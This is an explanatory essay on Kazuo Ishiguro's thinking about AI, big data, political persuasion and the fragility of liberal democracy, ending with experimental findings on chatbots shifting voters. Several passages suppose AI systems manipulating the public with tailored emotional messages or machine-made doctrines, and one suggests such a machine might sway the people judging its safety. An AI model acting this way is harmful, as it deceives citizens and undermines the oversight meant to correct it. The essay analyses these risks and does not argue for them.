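# Kazuo Ishiguro on AI, big data, political persuasion and liberal democracy

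## What troubled Ishiguro about politics before he warned of AI persuasion?

Kazuo Ishiguro, the British novelist who won the 2017 Nobel Prize in Literature, has warned since 2021 that machines able to read and move human emotion could become political tools. Researchers call it AI persuasion when text, speech or images from an AI system change what people believe or feel, or how they vote. Ishiguro's worries about politics began long before his worries about AI persuasion. They grew out of Margaret Thatcher's Britain, the Brexit vote and economic policies after the Cold War. When he first included AI among these worries, he saw it as a threat to jobs and equality.

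Ishiguro was born in Nagasaki in 1954 to a survivor of the atomic bomb and a marine scientist, and moved to England at five, according to Maclean's in *Kazuo Ishiguro's newest book is an 'emotional reply'*. His best-known novels are *The Remains of the Day* (1989), about an English butler who spent his best years serving a Nazi sympathiser, and *Never Let Me Go* (2005), about clones raised for their organs. The Swedish Academy's press release, *The Nobel Prize in Literature 2017*, credited him with uncovering "the abyss beneath our illusory sense of connection with the world". His work is available in more than 50 languages, according to The Booker Prizes. His next novel, a comic spy story set in London in 1938, is due in March 2027, as Italie (2026) reported in *A new Ishiguro novel heads to 1930s England*.

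### Klara and the Sun

*Klara and the Sun* (2021) was his first novel after the prize and prompted most of his public comments about AI. Its narrator, Klara, is an Artificial Friend, a solar-powered robot that looks like a child and is built to keep lonely children company. A mother buys her for Josie, who is fourteen and seriously ill. Josie has been "lifted", or genetically edited to raise her intelligence at some risk to her health. Her sister, who was also lifted, has died. The novel is set in a future United States where machines have replaced many workers. DW's *'Klara and the Sun,' Kazuo Ishiguro's new novel* (2021) describes the result as a caste system that separates people still useful to society from those it has discarded. Children learn alone on devices instead of going to school, as WNYC's *Kazuo Ishiguro Draws On His Songwriting Past To Write Novels* notes. Taika Waititi's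 film of the book reached cinemas in October 2026, the same month the singer Dua Lipa discussed the novel with Ishiguro for her book club, in Service95's *Dua & Kazuo Ishiguro Discuss 'Klara And The Sun'* (2026).

Klara is kind, as Ishiguro intended. He told Maclean's that she is neither menacing nor deceptive, and that he put his concerns into the background of the story, in a society that "could go either way". He set the novel in America partly because the country struck him as young and fragile, which suited his portrayal of a country fragmenting once there is not enough work for everyone.

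One of those background concerns is big data, the very large records of what people do that companies and governments use to find patterns and predict behaviour. In American Libraries' *Newsmaker* (2021), Ishiguro observed that people increasingly believe algorithms and data can map a personality. In the novel, this becomes a private question about whether an algorithmic copy of someone you love could replace them. That question concerns a person's uniqueness rather than elections. But the same sort of record also feeds recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees next based on the past behaviour of that user and similar users. A common fear is that these algorithms build echo chambers, where people mostly meet views that match their own. Echo chambers existed before computers, though, and can also form at a dinner table or within a profession.

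To follow Ishiguro's political thinking, readers need two more terms. Liberal democracy is government by elected representatives whose power is limited by law, individual rights and independent institutions. Populism presents politics as a struggle between a virtuous people and a corrupt elite, and its leaders claim that they alone speak for the people. The two can conflict even when a populist wins a fair vote, because a leader who makes that claim has little reason to accept a court or a newspaper as a legitimate check.

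### Backing the wrong cause

For most of his career Ishiguro kept out of political argument. Hayes (2017), in *Kazuo Ishiguro*, contrasts him with contemporaries such as Salman Rushdie and Ian McEwan, who spoke often as public intellectuals. One exception came in January 2016, before the Brexit referendum, in his foreword to a new edition of *An Artist of the Floating World*, his 1986 novel about a painter who had lent his talent to Japanese militarism. He wrote that the divisions of the early Thatcher years had shaped the book. He remembered the pressure on everyone to take sides, and the "rigid certainties" of factions that were often young. He also remembered fearing that time would show he had backed "a wrong, shameful, even evil cause" with the best of intentions.

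Ishiguro worried about the judgement of decent people in heated periods, who cannot easily see past the passions of the day and may realise what cause they served only when it is too late to choose another. The butler in *The Remains of the Day* makes the same mistake while working in a country house. Loyalty and professional pride, supported by the climate of opinion, are enough to mislead such people without technically sophisticated propaganda.

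Ishiguro spoke out further after the referendum of June 2016. Within days of the vote to leave the European Union, he published an essay in the Financial Times, which New Statesman's *Leader* (2017) quotes at length. He wrote that he was angry that a "myopic process" in Britain should undermine one of the few real successes of modern history, Europe's move from total war to a community of liberal democracies. Hayes adds that the essay warned of a far-right revival and called for someone to unite a divided, leaderless nation around "its essentially decent heart". Ishiguro's Nobel lecture eighteen months later repeats word for word the essay's description of Europe as a "much-envied region of liberal democracies living in near-borderless friendship". The political part of the lecture clearly began as a response to Brexit.

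At this point, his worries about technology were separate from his worries about politics. Around the time the Science Museum in London opened a mathematics gallery containing a machine his father had built to predict storm surges, he named gene editing, robotics and AI as the three fields about to transform life. Futurism's *Kazuo Ishiguro*, which gives his views second-hand, reports that he worried gene editing could produce a class of people superior to the rest. He also worried that intellectual capital was moving from universities and publicly funded laboratories to "the Silicon Valley masters of the universe", with little regulation following it. The second worry is closer to his later concerns because it is about who holds power over a technology, but he did not yet connect that power with voters.

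### The Nobel lecture

Ishiguro delivered his Nobel lecture, *My Twentieth Century Evening* (Ishiguro, 2017), in Stockholm on 7 December 2017. Most of it is about the small private moments that made him a writer, including a winter in a Norfolk attic and a Tom Waits song that led him to let the butler's composure crack. He comes to politics through memory. After visiting Auschwitz in 1999, he began to ask what a nation's memories are, where they are kept and how they are "shaped and controlled". This is the closest he comes in the lecture to discussing the manipulation of a whole public, but his subject there is war and its aftermath, and he does not mention machines.

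In the closing pages, Ishiguro turns to the present and begins by admitting he had recently realised that he had been living in a bubble for years. His world of ironic, liberal-minded people was much smaller than he had supposed, and he had missed the frustration and anxiety of many people around him. By the definition above, this was an echo chamber, but a social one made of friends and colleagues, and he does not blame a screen for it.

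The events of 2016 forced Ishiguro to admit that the "unstoppable advance of liberal-humanist values", which he had taken for granted since childhood, might have been an illusion. He cites surprising and depressing political events in Europe and America, without naming the Brexit vote or the election of Donald Trump, as well as terrorist attacks around the world.

He then explains why the illusion was so easy to believe. His generation had watched its elders turn a continent of dictatorship and genocide into a region of friendly democracies. It also saw the colonial empires fall and progress made for women, for gay people and against racism. The contest between capitalism and communism seemed to end happily. Ishiguro's point is that people had made these gains and could undo them, though anyone who had lived through those decades might reasonably have believed that history naturally moved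 that way.

Ishiguro sees the years since the fall of the Berlin Wall as a time of complacency and lost opportunities, when governments let enormous inequalities of wealth and opportunity grow within and between nations. In particular, he says, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the long austerity that ordinary people bore after the 2008 financial crash led to a present in which "Far Right ideologies and tribal nationalisms proliferate". In his view, racism is rising again, no progressive cause unites people, and even rich democracies are splitting into camps that compete for resources or power.

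This explanation takes up only a few sentences of a lecture about literature, and it has gaps. It is easy to see how austerity could lead to resentment, but much harder to see how the Iraq war could lead to nationalism in, say, a French or Hungarian town, and Ishiguro does not explain it. He also never uses the word populism. His target is narrower, since populist movements also exist on the left and need not be nationalist. He argues that people turned to the far right because governments had failed them in ways they could feel, and because comfortable people like himself had not been looking. In this account the grievances are real and nobody has planted them, so the remedy would presumably be better policy and more attention to those who lost out.

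False news was already a common topic by then. Hayes reports that when the prize was announced in October, Ishiguro joked that in an age of false news he had thought the announcement was a mistake. But two months later he gave false news no role in his account of what had gone wrong.

Ishiguro turns to AI only after this diagnosis, describing it as "around the corner", or perhaps already here. He groups it with robotics and with gene-editing techniques such as CRISPR, a tool for altering DNA at chosen points. He says these technologies will bring amazing, life-saving benefits, but may also create "savage meritocracies that resemble apartheid" and mass unemployment, even among today's professional elites.

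The first of those phrases needs explaining. A meritocracy gives people positions according to ability, and people usually defend it on the ground that ability can turn up in any family. If parents can buy ability for their children before birth, that defence fails, and the ranking becomes something close to a hereditary caste. The lifted children of *Klara and the Sun* live in such a society. In Ishiguro's sentence, this danger comes mainly from gene editing, while the unemployment comes from AI and robotics.

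In 2017, Ishiguro thought AI would cause political trouble through its effect on the labour market. Machines would take jobs, the gap between winners and losers would widen, and camps already competing for resources would have more to fight over. He expected "arguments, fights and wars" as societies struggled to adjust. When he discussed AI, he did not mention elections, social media or data about voters. His later warning about machines that move emotion does not depend on job losses, because such a machine could influence a prosperous and fully employed electorate just as well.

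Ishiguro gives emotion a large and positive role in the lecture. He says stories matter because they communicate feelings across borders and divides; one person tells another how life feels and asks whether it feels the same to them. He therefore closes by asking the literary world to include more voices from beyond the elite cultures of rich countries and to stay open to new forms, since in a time of division "we must listen". Three days later, in his *Banquet speech* (2017), he spoke of "growing tribal enmities" and praised the Nobel Prize as an idea that helps people think past the walls that divide them. He had not yet considered in public what might happen if something other than a person acquired a storyteller's skill.

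### How he came to know about AI

Ishiguro learned about AI by reading and by talking to people who build it. He told the American television programme A Word on Words in 2021 that he had followed AI and gene technology for a number of years without expecting to write about them. Leading scientists invited him to seminars, and one prominent AI pioneer, whom he did not name, showed him round his headquarters and met him several times over lunch or coffee to exchange ideas. He had also visited DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Stewart (2021), in *Kazuo Ishiguro on His New Novel 'Klara and the Sun'*, reports that he went as the "creative one" in a meeting about the technology's potential, and felt a little out of his depth among the programmers. He used material from such conversations directly in *Klara and the Sun*. He told Maclean's that he was never conscious of borrowing from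 science fiction while writing it, as he had been with *Never Let Me Go*.

These contacts did not turn him against AI. He described it to Stewart as "alarming and exciting at the same time", and thought it might one day produce a new kind of literature, as modernism once had. He told DW that he was not "terribly frightened" of it. The fears he did express in these conversations were largely the ones he had raised in Stockholm. He talked to DW about a society in which not everyone can have a job, though he added that AI systems would make many important decisions in people's lives. When the Irish Times, in *Kazuo Ishiguro*, read his sentence about savage meritocracies back to him, he replied that he did worry, "because it's on us already", and went on to talk about CRISPR. The reading list he gave A Word on Words hints at a wider interest. Alongside two English novels, he recommended Shoshana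 Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, a study of companies that profit by recording people's behaviour to predict and steer it.

Ishiguro has been careful not to claim to be an expert on any of this. He joked to The Irish Times that he had to guard against "genius syndrome", in which a laureate comes to believe he is a genius at everything and his career goes haywire. In *An Old Writer Looks at the New World*, an interview by Stano for the Polish magazine Przekrój, he said the phrase came from scientists who had won the prize and had watched colleagues make fools of themselves in fields they knew nothing about. He suspected that winners in literature were just as vulnerable, though their embarrassment would be harder to spot, and he reminded himself that he had won for "something quite small".

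Ishiguro told American Libraries that conferences invite laureates to speak on subjects they do not understand, and that campaigners want their names on petitions, because a laureate is "a piece of currency" and nobody much cares what he knows. He hoped to resist the temptation. If we take him at his word, his Nobel Prize gives his views on AI no extra authority. He is an attentive outsider with unusually good access to the people building the technology and forty years' practice in making readers feel things.

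## How did he think machines could learn to sway the public?

Ishiguro's route from data to political influence has four steps: computers record what people do, software uses the records to map a personality, a machine that understands emotion writes a story that makes a reader cry, and the same skill is then used in politics. He discussed these steps in separate conversations, most of them in the spring of 2021, when he was promoting *Klara and the Sun*. He stated the last two fairly directly. He raised the first two while talking about love and about whether anyone is irreplaceable, so their connection with politics is an inference.

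### From records to a personality

Ishiguro told American Libraries that people increasingly think data can define someone, but he did not say they were right. He was just as tentative five years later with Dua Lipa, when he asked whether our idea of being human would change profoundly once people saw themselves as "a set of tendencies" that could be mapped. They were discussing whether each person has something singular that data alone cannot capture, according to Service95, and did not mention elections.

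In TimesLIVE's *The way we love now*, Ishiguro came closer to saying that the predictions work. He said that whenever we go online or switch on a television, someone recommends "what we might want to be", and is startlingly often right. He thought this was wearing away people's sense of being special. He also linked it to religion, since most faiths suppose that each person has something invisible inside that gives them a special relationship with a god. Big data raises the question of whether that idea is a "superstitious hangover" from an older age. Ishiguro has never been religious, but he said part of that thinking was hardwired into him.

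The software that startled him can work from very little. Suppose a streaming service wants to know whether Nora would enjoy a quiet family film. It has records of her and three other viewers:

| Viewer | Courtroom drama | Spy series | Wartime romance | Football documentary | Family film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | finished | finished | finished | gave up | not yet seen |
| Omar | finished | finished | finished | gave up | finished |
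| Priya | finished | finished | gave up | gave up | finished |
| Quentin | gave up | gave up | finished | finished | gave up |

A simple recommendation algorithm first measures how closely each viewer's behaviour matches Nora's. Omar matches her on all four programmes, which gives him a weight of 1. Priya matches her on three of the four, for a weight of 0.75, and Quentin on only one, for 0.25. The algorithm adds the weights of those who finished the family film and divides by the total of all the weights: (1 + 0.75) ÷ (1 + 0.75 + 0.25) = 0.875. This score is high, so the algorithm puts the film at the top of Nora's screen. If she watches it to the end, her choice becomes another entry in the table and improves the next prediction.

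This calculation doesn't include why Nora likes what she likes. She may be drawn to stories about duty, or she may dislike football. Large services compare millions of people and use many more signals, such as how long someone pauses over a picture, but they too can predict behaviour without explaining it. The results can also seem more uncanny than they are, because one good suggestion out of twenty is enough to make a viewer wonder how the service knew, and most people forget the other nineteen.

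The same arithmetic works if the columns are posts about immigration or taxes. Predicting Nora's vote does not change it, but a campaign can influence her by using predictions to choose what to send her. It might have one advertisement about hospital waiting times, another about crime and a third about petrol prices. If it has records of how people like Nora responded to each, it can send her the one with the highest score for her and send her neighbour a different one. Sending people different political messages according to data about them is called microtargeting.

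Ishiguro did not describe microtargeting to American Libraries, TimesLIVE or Dua Lipa, but his remarks about data have no bearing on politics without some mechanism like it. He knew at least the commercial version from Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism.

### A novel that makes a reader cry

His remarks about machines and emotion begin with novel writing. He told Stewart that the new kind of literature would be more than a perfect imitation of Ian McEwan, because AI "does see things in a different way". He expected machines to compete with novelists and perhaps surpass them, and he was calm about it. He said that writers like him had held their positions for too long, and that younger people would find it hard to step up until the older writers moved aside.

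Ishiguro was much less calm in a remark that opens an episode on emotion in *Human versus AI* (Parker, 2024), a podcast of fourteen essays on traits that people once thought only humans had. He says that a program able to write "a novel that can make me cry" would have crossed a remarkable line, because it would show that AI can understand human emotions and has a capacity for empathy. He worries that humans would find it "very difficult" to keep control of that situation.

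Parker does not say where or when Ishiguro made the remark. It must date from before 20 March 2024, when the episode came out, but it could be older or newer than the 2021 interviews. The quotation also has an ellipsis between the sentences about empathy and control, so anything he said there to connect them is missing. The quoted words do not mention politics.

The first half of the remark is overstated. Making someone cry is weak evidence of understanding, since people also cry at photographs, old songs and the smell of a dead parent's coat. A program could learn from thousands of sad novels which scenes tend to move readers, much as the streaming service learned about Nora, and arrange them effectively without understanding grief.

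Ishiguro was more careful when he discussed Klara, his own fictional robot. He told TimesLIVE that she learns to read signals in people's behaviour and to conclude that someone is sad or lonely, but that whether she really understands, empathises or has emotions of her own was "an open question for me". He wanted readers to think about it for themselves.

Ishiguro's worry about control would still hold if machines could not truly empathise. Empathy can mean recognising what another person feels, or it can mean sharing that feeling or caring about it. A con artist needs a good deal of the first and does better without the second. A machine that could recognise people's feelings and produce them on demand, while caring about nobody, would be at least as dangerous in politics as one that truly empathised.

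The quotation also doesn't explain why such a machine would be hard to control. One plausible reason is that its stories could affect the judgement of the people who read them to decide whether they are safe. Another is that people value being moved. They buy books that move them and recommend them to friends, so a government that restricted the machine would be taking away something its citizens enjoyed.

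### From fiction to political ideas

In an interview with Harper's Bazaar in April 2021, Ishiguro himself moved from imagining a program that writes novels to imagining one that can devise political ideas and market them. He gave communism and money as examples of ideas on the scale he had in mind.

Communism and money are revealing examples because both reorganised whole societies by changing what people took for granted about one another. Communism gave millions of people an account of why they were poor, who was to blame and how history would end. Money is also an idea, though it is so familiar that it hardly seems like one. A banknote buys bread only because the baker expects the next person to accept it too. A program that produced a comparable idea would do far more than write campaign messages to help a candidate win a seat.

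The example therefore contains two dangers that need different remedies. In the first, a party that already knows what it wants uses AI as a campaign tool to write its speeches, test its slogans and decide who receives which advertisement. People still choose the aims and are responsible for them. Voters can punish the party at the next election, and a regulator can demand its records or limit its spending.

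In the other case, AI is the source of the political idea. People find a machine-written doctrine convincing and follow it, perhaps without knowing where it came from. There may be no one to punish, since this could happen without anyone intending it and without the machine having ambitions. A company could ask a program for whatever text holds readers' attention longest, and the program could produce a new creed because creeds hold attention well.

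Some cases between these are harder to sort. For example, a campaign manager could ask a program for five hundred party platforms, try them on simulated voters and adopt the one with the most support. She would have chosen the platform and her candidate would answer for it, but no person would have thought of it, and she might be able to say only that it tested well, not why it is right. Machine-made ideas may be more likely to enter politics this way than through a program that starts a movement by itself.

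A political idea produced by a machine can still be good. A program might produce a fairer pension formula that no party had thought of, and citizens could examine it and adopt it for good reasons. The unfamiliar way of seeing that Ishiguro welcomed in fiction when he spoke to Stewart could be useful in politics too. The danger comes from the combination he described to Harper's Bazaar, a program that produces an idea and is also good at marketing it. People might then accept the idea because of how it was marketed, without judging it.

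He had some reason to think people would go along. When DW asked him that same spring why his characters never rebel, he replied that people are not good at rebelling. By and large they accept orders and their fate, he said, and even in the free and prosperous West he saw people who stayed in violent families and bad situations. He was talking about his butler and about Klara, and did not apply the point to AI. It also applies better to people living under an existing order than to people deciding whether to join a new one, since communism first won its followers by asking them to rebel. He added that the butler does make an important journey, from thinking one set of values correct to thinking that it was not. The butler changed his mind about an English lord, and people could presumably do the same about a machine's doctrine, though it took the butler most of his life.

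### One reader and an electorate

The weakest step in the reasoning is the move from making a reader cry to changing the public's mind. Someone who reads a novel has chosen it and hopes it will move her. She gives it ten hours of attention, mostly alone, and nobody interrupts to contradict it as a political opponent would. She also doesn't have to act on what she feels, so she can cry over *The Remains of the Day* and still vote as she would have before.

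A voter is a much more difficult audience than a reader. Most people give politics a few distracted minutes a day, and they come to it with loyalties they may have inherited from their parents. They know that campaigns want something from them. For every message they hear from one side, they are likely to hear another from its opponents, as well as the opinions of relatives. A machine that moves one reader has succeeded under nearly ideal conditions for persuasion. Rival parties can also use machines of their own, which may cancel out much of the effect.

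The best reply is that a machine could write something different for each reader. Ishiguro has to find words that will work on strangers all over the world, and he cannot revise a page because a particular reader in Leeds has lost interest. A machine could write to that reader alone, using the map of her tendencies, and try a different story the next day if the first did not work. It could do the same for everyone else on the electoral roll. A human canvasser who manages twenty conversations in an evening would need 50,000 evenings to reach a million voters. Software could hold those conversations in the same week, at a small cost for each, and then repeat them. The mapping of personality, which Ishiguro discussed as a matter of love and uniqueness, is therefore also important to his political argument.

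The machine also wouldn't have to sway many people. In an electorate of one million that divides 505,000 to 495,000, the losing side would win if 5,001 of the other side's voters switched. That is about one voter in every 200, and the other 199 could truthfully report that the messages had no effect on them. Experiments, rather than an argument from novels, would have to show how often AI persuasion achieves even that much.

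Tailoring messages to each person would help a machine run a political campaign more than it would help it create an ideology. Votes count the same whatever the reasons behind them, so a party gains if one person supports it over hospitals and another over petrol prices, even if the two would disagree about everything else. But people have to share an idea on the scale of communism or money for it to work. A baker accepts a banknote because he and his customers believe the same thing about it, and communists read the same pamphlets and went to the same meetings. A machine that gave each person a private version of a doctrine might win many converts who had no cause in common. To found a movement, it would have to spread much the same message to everybody, in public, where its opponents could answer.

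## Why did he think liberal democracy fragile, and what gave him hope?

On 1 March 2021, the day before *Klara and the Sun* came out, Ishiguro appeared on Krishnan Guru-Murthy's podcast, Ways to Change the World. Channel 4 News, in *Nobel-winning author Kazuo Ishiguro on artificial intelligence and why he writes* (2021), introduced the novel as science fiction on the surface but mostly about love. Its description of the episode lists two subjects, the effect of AI on human relationships and Ishiguro's fears for the future of liberal democracy. The description is in the broadcaster's words and does not connect the two subjects, so it is evidence that he had such fears in early 2021 but not of what he thought was causing them.

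When Ishiguro spoke to Maclean's, DW and A Word on Words that spring, he did not connect the two subjects through the familiar argument that recommendation algorithms sort people into echo chambers, where they grow angrier and turn to populists. He mentioned neither populism nor echo chambers. His remarks to TimesLIVE about online recommendations concerned individuality, and the "bubble" in his Nobel lecture was a social one.

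### What could break

Ishiguro gave his reasons for thinking democracy fragile in several interviews. He told Maclean's shortly before publication that events "just in the last few months" had shown how fragile American society was. He did not name the events, but those months included Donald Trump's refusal to accept his election defeat and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. America's youth as a nation cannot be the whole explanation, because Europe, as he immediately recalled, had had savagery and the Holocaust.

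He was more specific in an online talk for The Guardian on 2 March. Maginty (2021), in *An Enjoyable Discussion*, recalls him contrasting the world's need for scientific truth during the pandemic with half of American voters believing that the election was stolen from Trump. Half is too high, because polls found that most Republicans believed this but only a minority of voters overall did. Ishiguro then asked what writers like him contributed with their emotional truths when scientific truth seemed to matter more.

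A false belief of this kind would threaten a democracy. A losing party gives up power because it accepts the count and expects another chance in a few years. If its supporters feel sure that the other side cheated, they will think they must resist the result to defend democracy, even if they are neither wicked nor hostile to elections.

Two days later Ishiguro described how decent people end up serving causes they do not understand. TSL's *Nobel Prize winner Kazuo Ishiguro captivates audience at Scripps Presents collaboration* quotes him as saying that most people, himself included, relate to political and economic power much as a servant or butler does. They do their small jobs as well as they can for an employer or a cause, but often "don't have the perspective" to see how others use their work. The problem here is limited knowledge, rather than the passions of the day he described in his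 memories of the Thatcher years. Voting does not solve it, because voters who cannot see what their own work is for will also struggle to judge what their government is doing.

The pace of change makes this harder. Ishiguro told WNYC that the society in his novel is going through profound changes and "doesn't quite know how to reorganize itself". The shortage of jobs he discussed with DW is one such change. He did not explain how this shortage would damage democracy, though in his Nobel lecture he had already linked economic hardship to the rise of the far right.

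Ishiguro's gravest remark about politics, which does not mention technology, was that the present is "a very fragile and dangerous moment". He made it in *Kazuo Ishiguro on the state of the planet*, after Mottram asked whether the eightieth anniversary of the end of the Second World War felt significant. Ishiguro said it did, and listed the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and the human rights conventions that followed the war. He said his generation had taken them for granted, flaws and all, and that he had never known a time when they were "so doubted and so challenged". The List, a British arts magazine, ran the interview for the March 2026 release of the film of *A Pale View of Hills*, his first novel, but the anniversary question suggests the two may have spoken in 2025.

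These international institutions vary in how closely they are connected with democracy at home. Human rights conventions directly support the liberal part of liberal democracy by limiting what an elected government may do to individuals. The International Monetary Fund lends to countries in financial trouble, and a country could lose faith in it and still hold fair elections. Ishiguro's worry extends beyond machines that influence voters, since governments can abandon a treaty without any help from AI.

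In the same interview he recalled seriously fearing nuclear war around 1982, when he went on large peace marches and the government sent out leaflets telling people to clear a space under the stairs and store emergency food in case of nuclear attack. He said people now forget how tense that period was and imagine that life simply got nicer until the Berlin Wall fell. He sees people's doubts about the institutions meant to prevent a catastrophe as new.

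### Emotion and truth

Ishiguro spoke most directly about manipulation in September 2022, when he visited New York University, which had chosen *Klara and the Sun* for its students to read together. In an interview for the student newspaper, WSN's *Kazuo Ishiguro on Joni Mitchell, ‘War and Peace’* (2022), a reporter asked him about the future of storytelling, and he brought up political division himself. He said that stories were a force for good however divided the world became, and that he would like to believe that writing and sharing them was "a counterforce".

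His argument starts, as in the Nobel lecture, from the idea that people use stories to exchange feelings. He added that this builds empathy, because it lets them understand where someone is coming from "emotionally and at the human level", even if that person's opinions seem alien.

The power to arouse emotion also makes stories dangerous. Ishiguro said that in a time of obvious divisions, people who arouse emotion through stories must make sure there is "some relationship to the truth", and must guard against manipulation and emotions that "aren't earned". Audiences should also stay critical of films, books and television, and keep asking whether a work is manipulating them or is "a genuine statement about some aspect of human existence". He said it was not enough for a story to make people cry. This is a stricter standard than in his remark about a program that writes novels, where he seemed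 to treat tears as proof that the program understood people.

He did not tell the newspaper what makes an emotion earned, but writers generally use the word when what came before justifies the feeling. Readers of *The Remains of the Day* spend the whole book watching the butler avoid his own life, so the emotion is earned when he finally admits that his heart is breaking. A charity advertisement that opens on a weeping child and leaves out what the charity does tries to move viewers without first justifying the feeling.

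Ishiguro also intends to move people, so that intention cannot be what separates manipulation from art. In TAG24's *Nobel Prize winner Kazuo Ishiguro talks about his first novel*, he explained that one of his methods is to use a narrator whose reluctance to express emotion can create a good deal of it in the reader. He has also described songwriting in terms an advertising agency might use for a jingle. He told the audience at the TSL event that a song has to lodge "almost virus-like" in people's heads, and that a songwriter wants to "lay an egg" there and annoy them with it for years.

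A relationship to the truth is also harder to define in fiction, since the events never happened. Ishiguro told WNYC that readers who weep over a character know the character isn't real. They respond metaphorically, because the character's fate has some bearing on their own lives. By that measure, a novel is true if life really goes the way it depicts. People do waste years on misplaced loyalty, so the butler's story passes. A novel in which every member of some minority is a thief fails, however skilfully the author builds emotion. But readers can apply this test only to parts of life they know, so someone who has never met a member of that minority may find the novel entirely convincing.

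A true story can mislead too. Suppose a town has 200,000 people, 20,000 of them immigrants, and its police record 400 assaults in a year. Immigrants committed 40 of them, in proportion to their share of the population. The local newspaper publishes a careful, moving account of each of those 40 and ignores the other 360. Every fact is right, and a reader's pity for each victim is justified, but after a year she believes that immigrants commit nearly all the violence in her town.

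Ishiguro's standard misses this case because it applies to one story at a time, and the falsehood is in the selection of stories. To notice it, the reader would need the total number of assaults, or a rival newspaper that reported the others. A recommendation algorithm could produce the same effect without any editor intending it, by showing her more of whatever she had read to the end.

Another remark of his offers a better way to tell art from propaganda. He told the Academy of Achievement, an American organisation that interviews prominent people, that when he uses a novel to ask the reader "do you feel this too?", he really is asking. A novel written in that spirit doesn't fail if the reader answers no, as when someone finishes *The Remains of the Day* thinking that the butler chose well. A campaign film does fail if the viewer is moved but votes for the other side.

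Even so, readers often can't tell a work's purpose from its text. A government could turn a sincere novel about sacrifice into propaganda by giving it to recruits, without changing a word. Propagandists can also be sincere, as the painter in *An Artist of the Floating World* was.

The phrase "a genuine statement" is ambiguous when applied to a story written by AI. If a statement is genuine only when somebody means it, a program without feelings can never make one, and none of its fiction qualifies, even the harmless kind. If the words only have to be true to life, a program's story can qualify just as a person's can. The second reading is more useful in politics, because voters can compare a message with what they know of the world but can't check whether its author, human or AI, meant it.

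On that reading, the standard catches an invented atrocity or an unsupported sentimental appeal, whether a person or a program wrote it. It is much less effective against carefully selected facts. It also works best on films and books with large audiences, because critics and friends can point out what one person missed. When a political message is written for a single person, nobody else sees it to argue about it.

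### Grounds for hope

Ishiguro was alarmed about AI, but he told Stewart in March 2021 that he was optimistic about the technological revolution as a whole. Much of that optimism was about medicine. He told Maclean's that CRISPR gene editing could save people from many of the things that now kill them, and might one day help against Covid if vaccines failed. Asked on A Word on Words whether he feared or celebrated technology, he said both.

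Four years later, in Ynetnews' *'There are times it's unhealthy to remember'*, an interview from the 2025 Cannes film festival, he said that the same things about AI worried and excited him as before. He thought it offered many opportunities but also "enormous dangers". He said he had learned a great deal from his friend Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, whom he met shortly after the company's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Ishiguro also said that he was less up to date now, and used neither ChatGPT nor social media. That his view stayed the same is therefore weak evidence that events have confirmed it, because he had little direct experience of the chatbots and feeds that reached the public in the meantime.

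He also finds hope in how people behave. He told NPR (2021) that his books had grown more optimistic about human nature as he got older, even as their backdrops grew darker. His characters cannot easily escape a cruel fate, but they try to treat each other well. This is a modest sort of hope for a democracy, because the clones' kindness to one another in *Never Let Me Go* does nothing to stop the system that kills them.

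His more political example is post-war Japan. He told Ynetnews that a nation that thinks too much about its past can split into factions and even fall into civil war. He said Japan moved from decades of fascism and violence to become one of the world's most stable liberal democracies partly because its people deliberately forgot. Forgetting, in his view, kept them from sinking into the bitterness of guilt and gave them the courage to move on. The example supports hope and worry equally, since a democracy built within one generation could presumably be lost as quickly.

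Ishiguro's view that forgetting helped Japan recover does not fit easily with his demand that stories keep some relation to the truth. In the 2021 Guardian talk, Maginty reports, he had described a historical amnesia in which people conveniently forget painful truths, and linked it to the protests that pulled down statues of slave traders. The silence that helped Japanese families recover also looked different to people in the countries Japan had invaded. Forgetting does not fully explain the recovery either, because Japan also adopted a new constitution under American occupation. Ishiguro allowed for some of this, saying that forgetting explained the recovery only "to some extent" and that the pain was surely still there somewhere.

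His greatest hope is in stories, but he has questioned it. He told A Word on Words that Germany and the Soviet Union had the greatest literature and music just before terrible things happened there. He was not sure that literature stops a society from going wrong, and admitted to "wobbly moments". He still believed that without stories people would end up profoundly lonely and civilisation could not function. He did not mention that empathy can also be partisan. A moving story about the victims on one side may bring its listeners closer together while making them hate the other side more.

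### Who has to act

In 2021, the remedy Ishiguro proposed most often was for societies to "reorganise" themselves. He told Maclean's that they would have to do so to accommodate gene editing, and described the inequality it might bring as a challenge to rise to. He told A Word on Words that they had to reorganise to benefit from AI and gene editing without letting them destroy civilisation. This appeal assumes that people still control the outcome, as does his 2026 conversation with Dua Lipa. According to Service95, when he wrote about "lifted" children he focused less on machines taking over than on the choices people make to secure their children's future, and what they might lose through those choices.

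He did not say what a reorganised society would look like. If machines take most of the work, people need another source of income, but he proposed neither a tax nor a state payment to provide it. In these interviews he also did not say who should supervise AI companies, whether parties should have to disclose messages written by a program, or what voter data campaigns may hold.

The reorganisation he called for mainly concerns jobs and inequality. He advised the students in New York to guard against manipulation by continually asking how a story is affecting them. That is a sensible habit, but it leaves each member of the audience to protect themselves, including the people he compared to butlers because they cannot see how others are using them.

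## What does research show about AI persuasion, feeds and echo chambers?

Experiments support Ishiguro's warning that machines can change people's political views, but the main method differs from the one he feared. AI systems have changed opinions mainly by making many factual claims, while emotional appeals and information about the person have added less. The effects are large compared with those of political campaigns, but they fade considerably within months. Almost all the evidence comes from paid participants.

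### How far a conversation moves people

Political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). Chatbots have had larger effects in experiments held around real elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election to place themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. Afterwards, people who had talked to the pro-Trump bot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who had talked to the pro-Harris bot. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections produced gaps of 10.0 and 9.9 points when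 the bots had their standard instructions.

These gaps combine the effects of two rival bots, so neither bot moved people that far by itself. Someone who moves from 20 to 23 on the scale still prefers Harris. When the researchers asked about votes instead, Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris bot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose her than those who had talked to the rival bot. The bots moved a candidate's opponents more than supporters. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of an average political advertisement.

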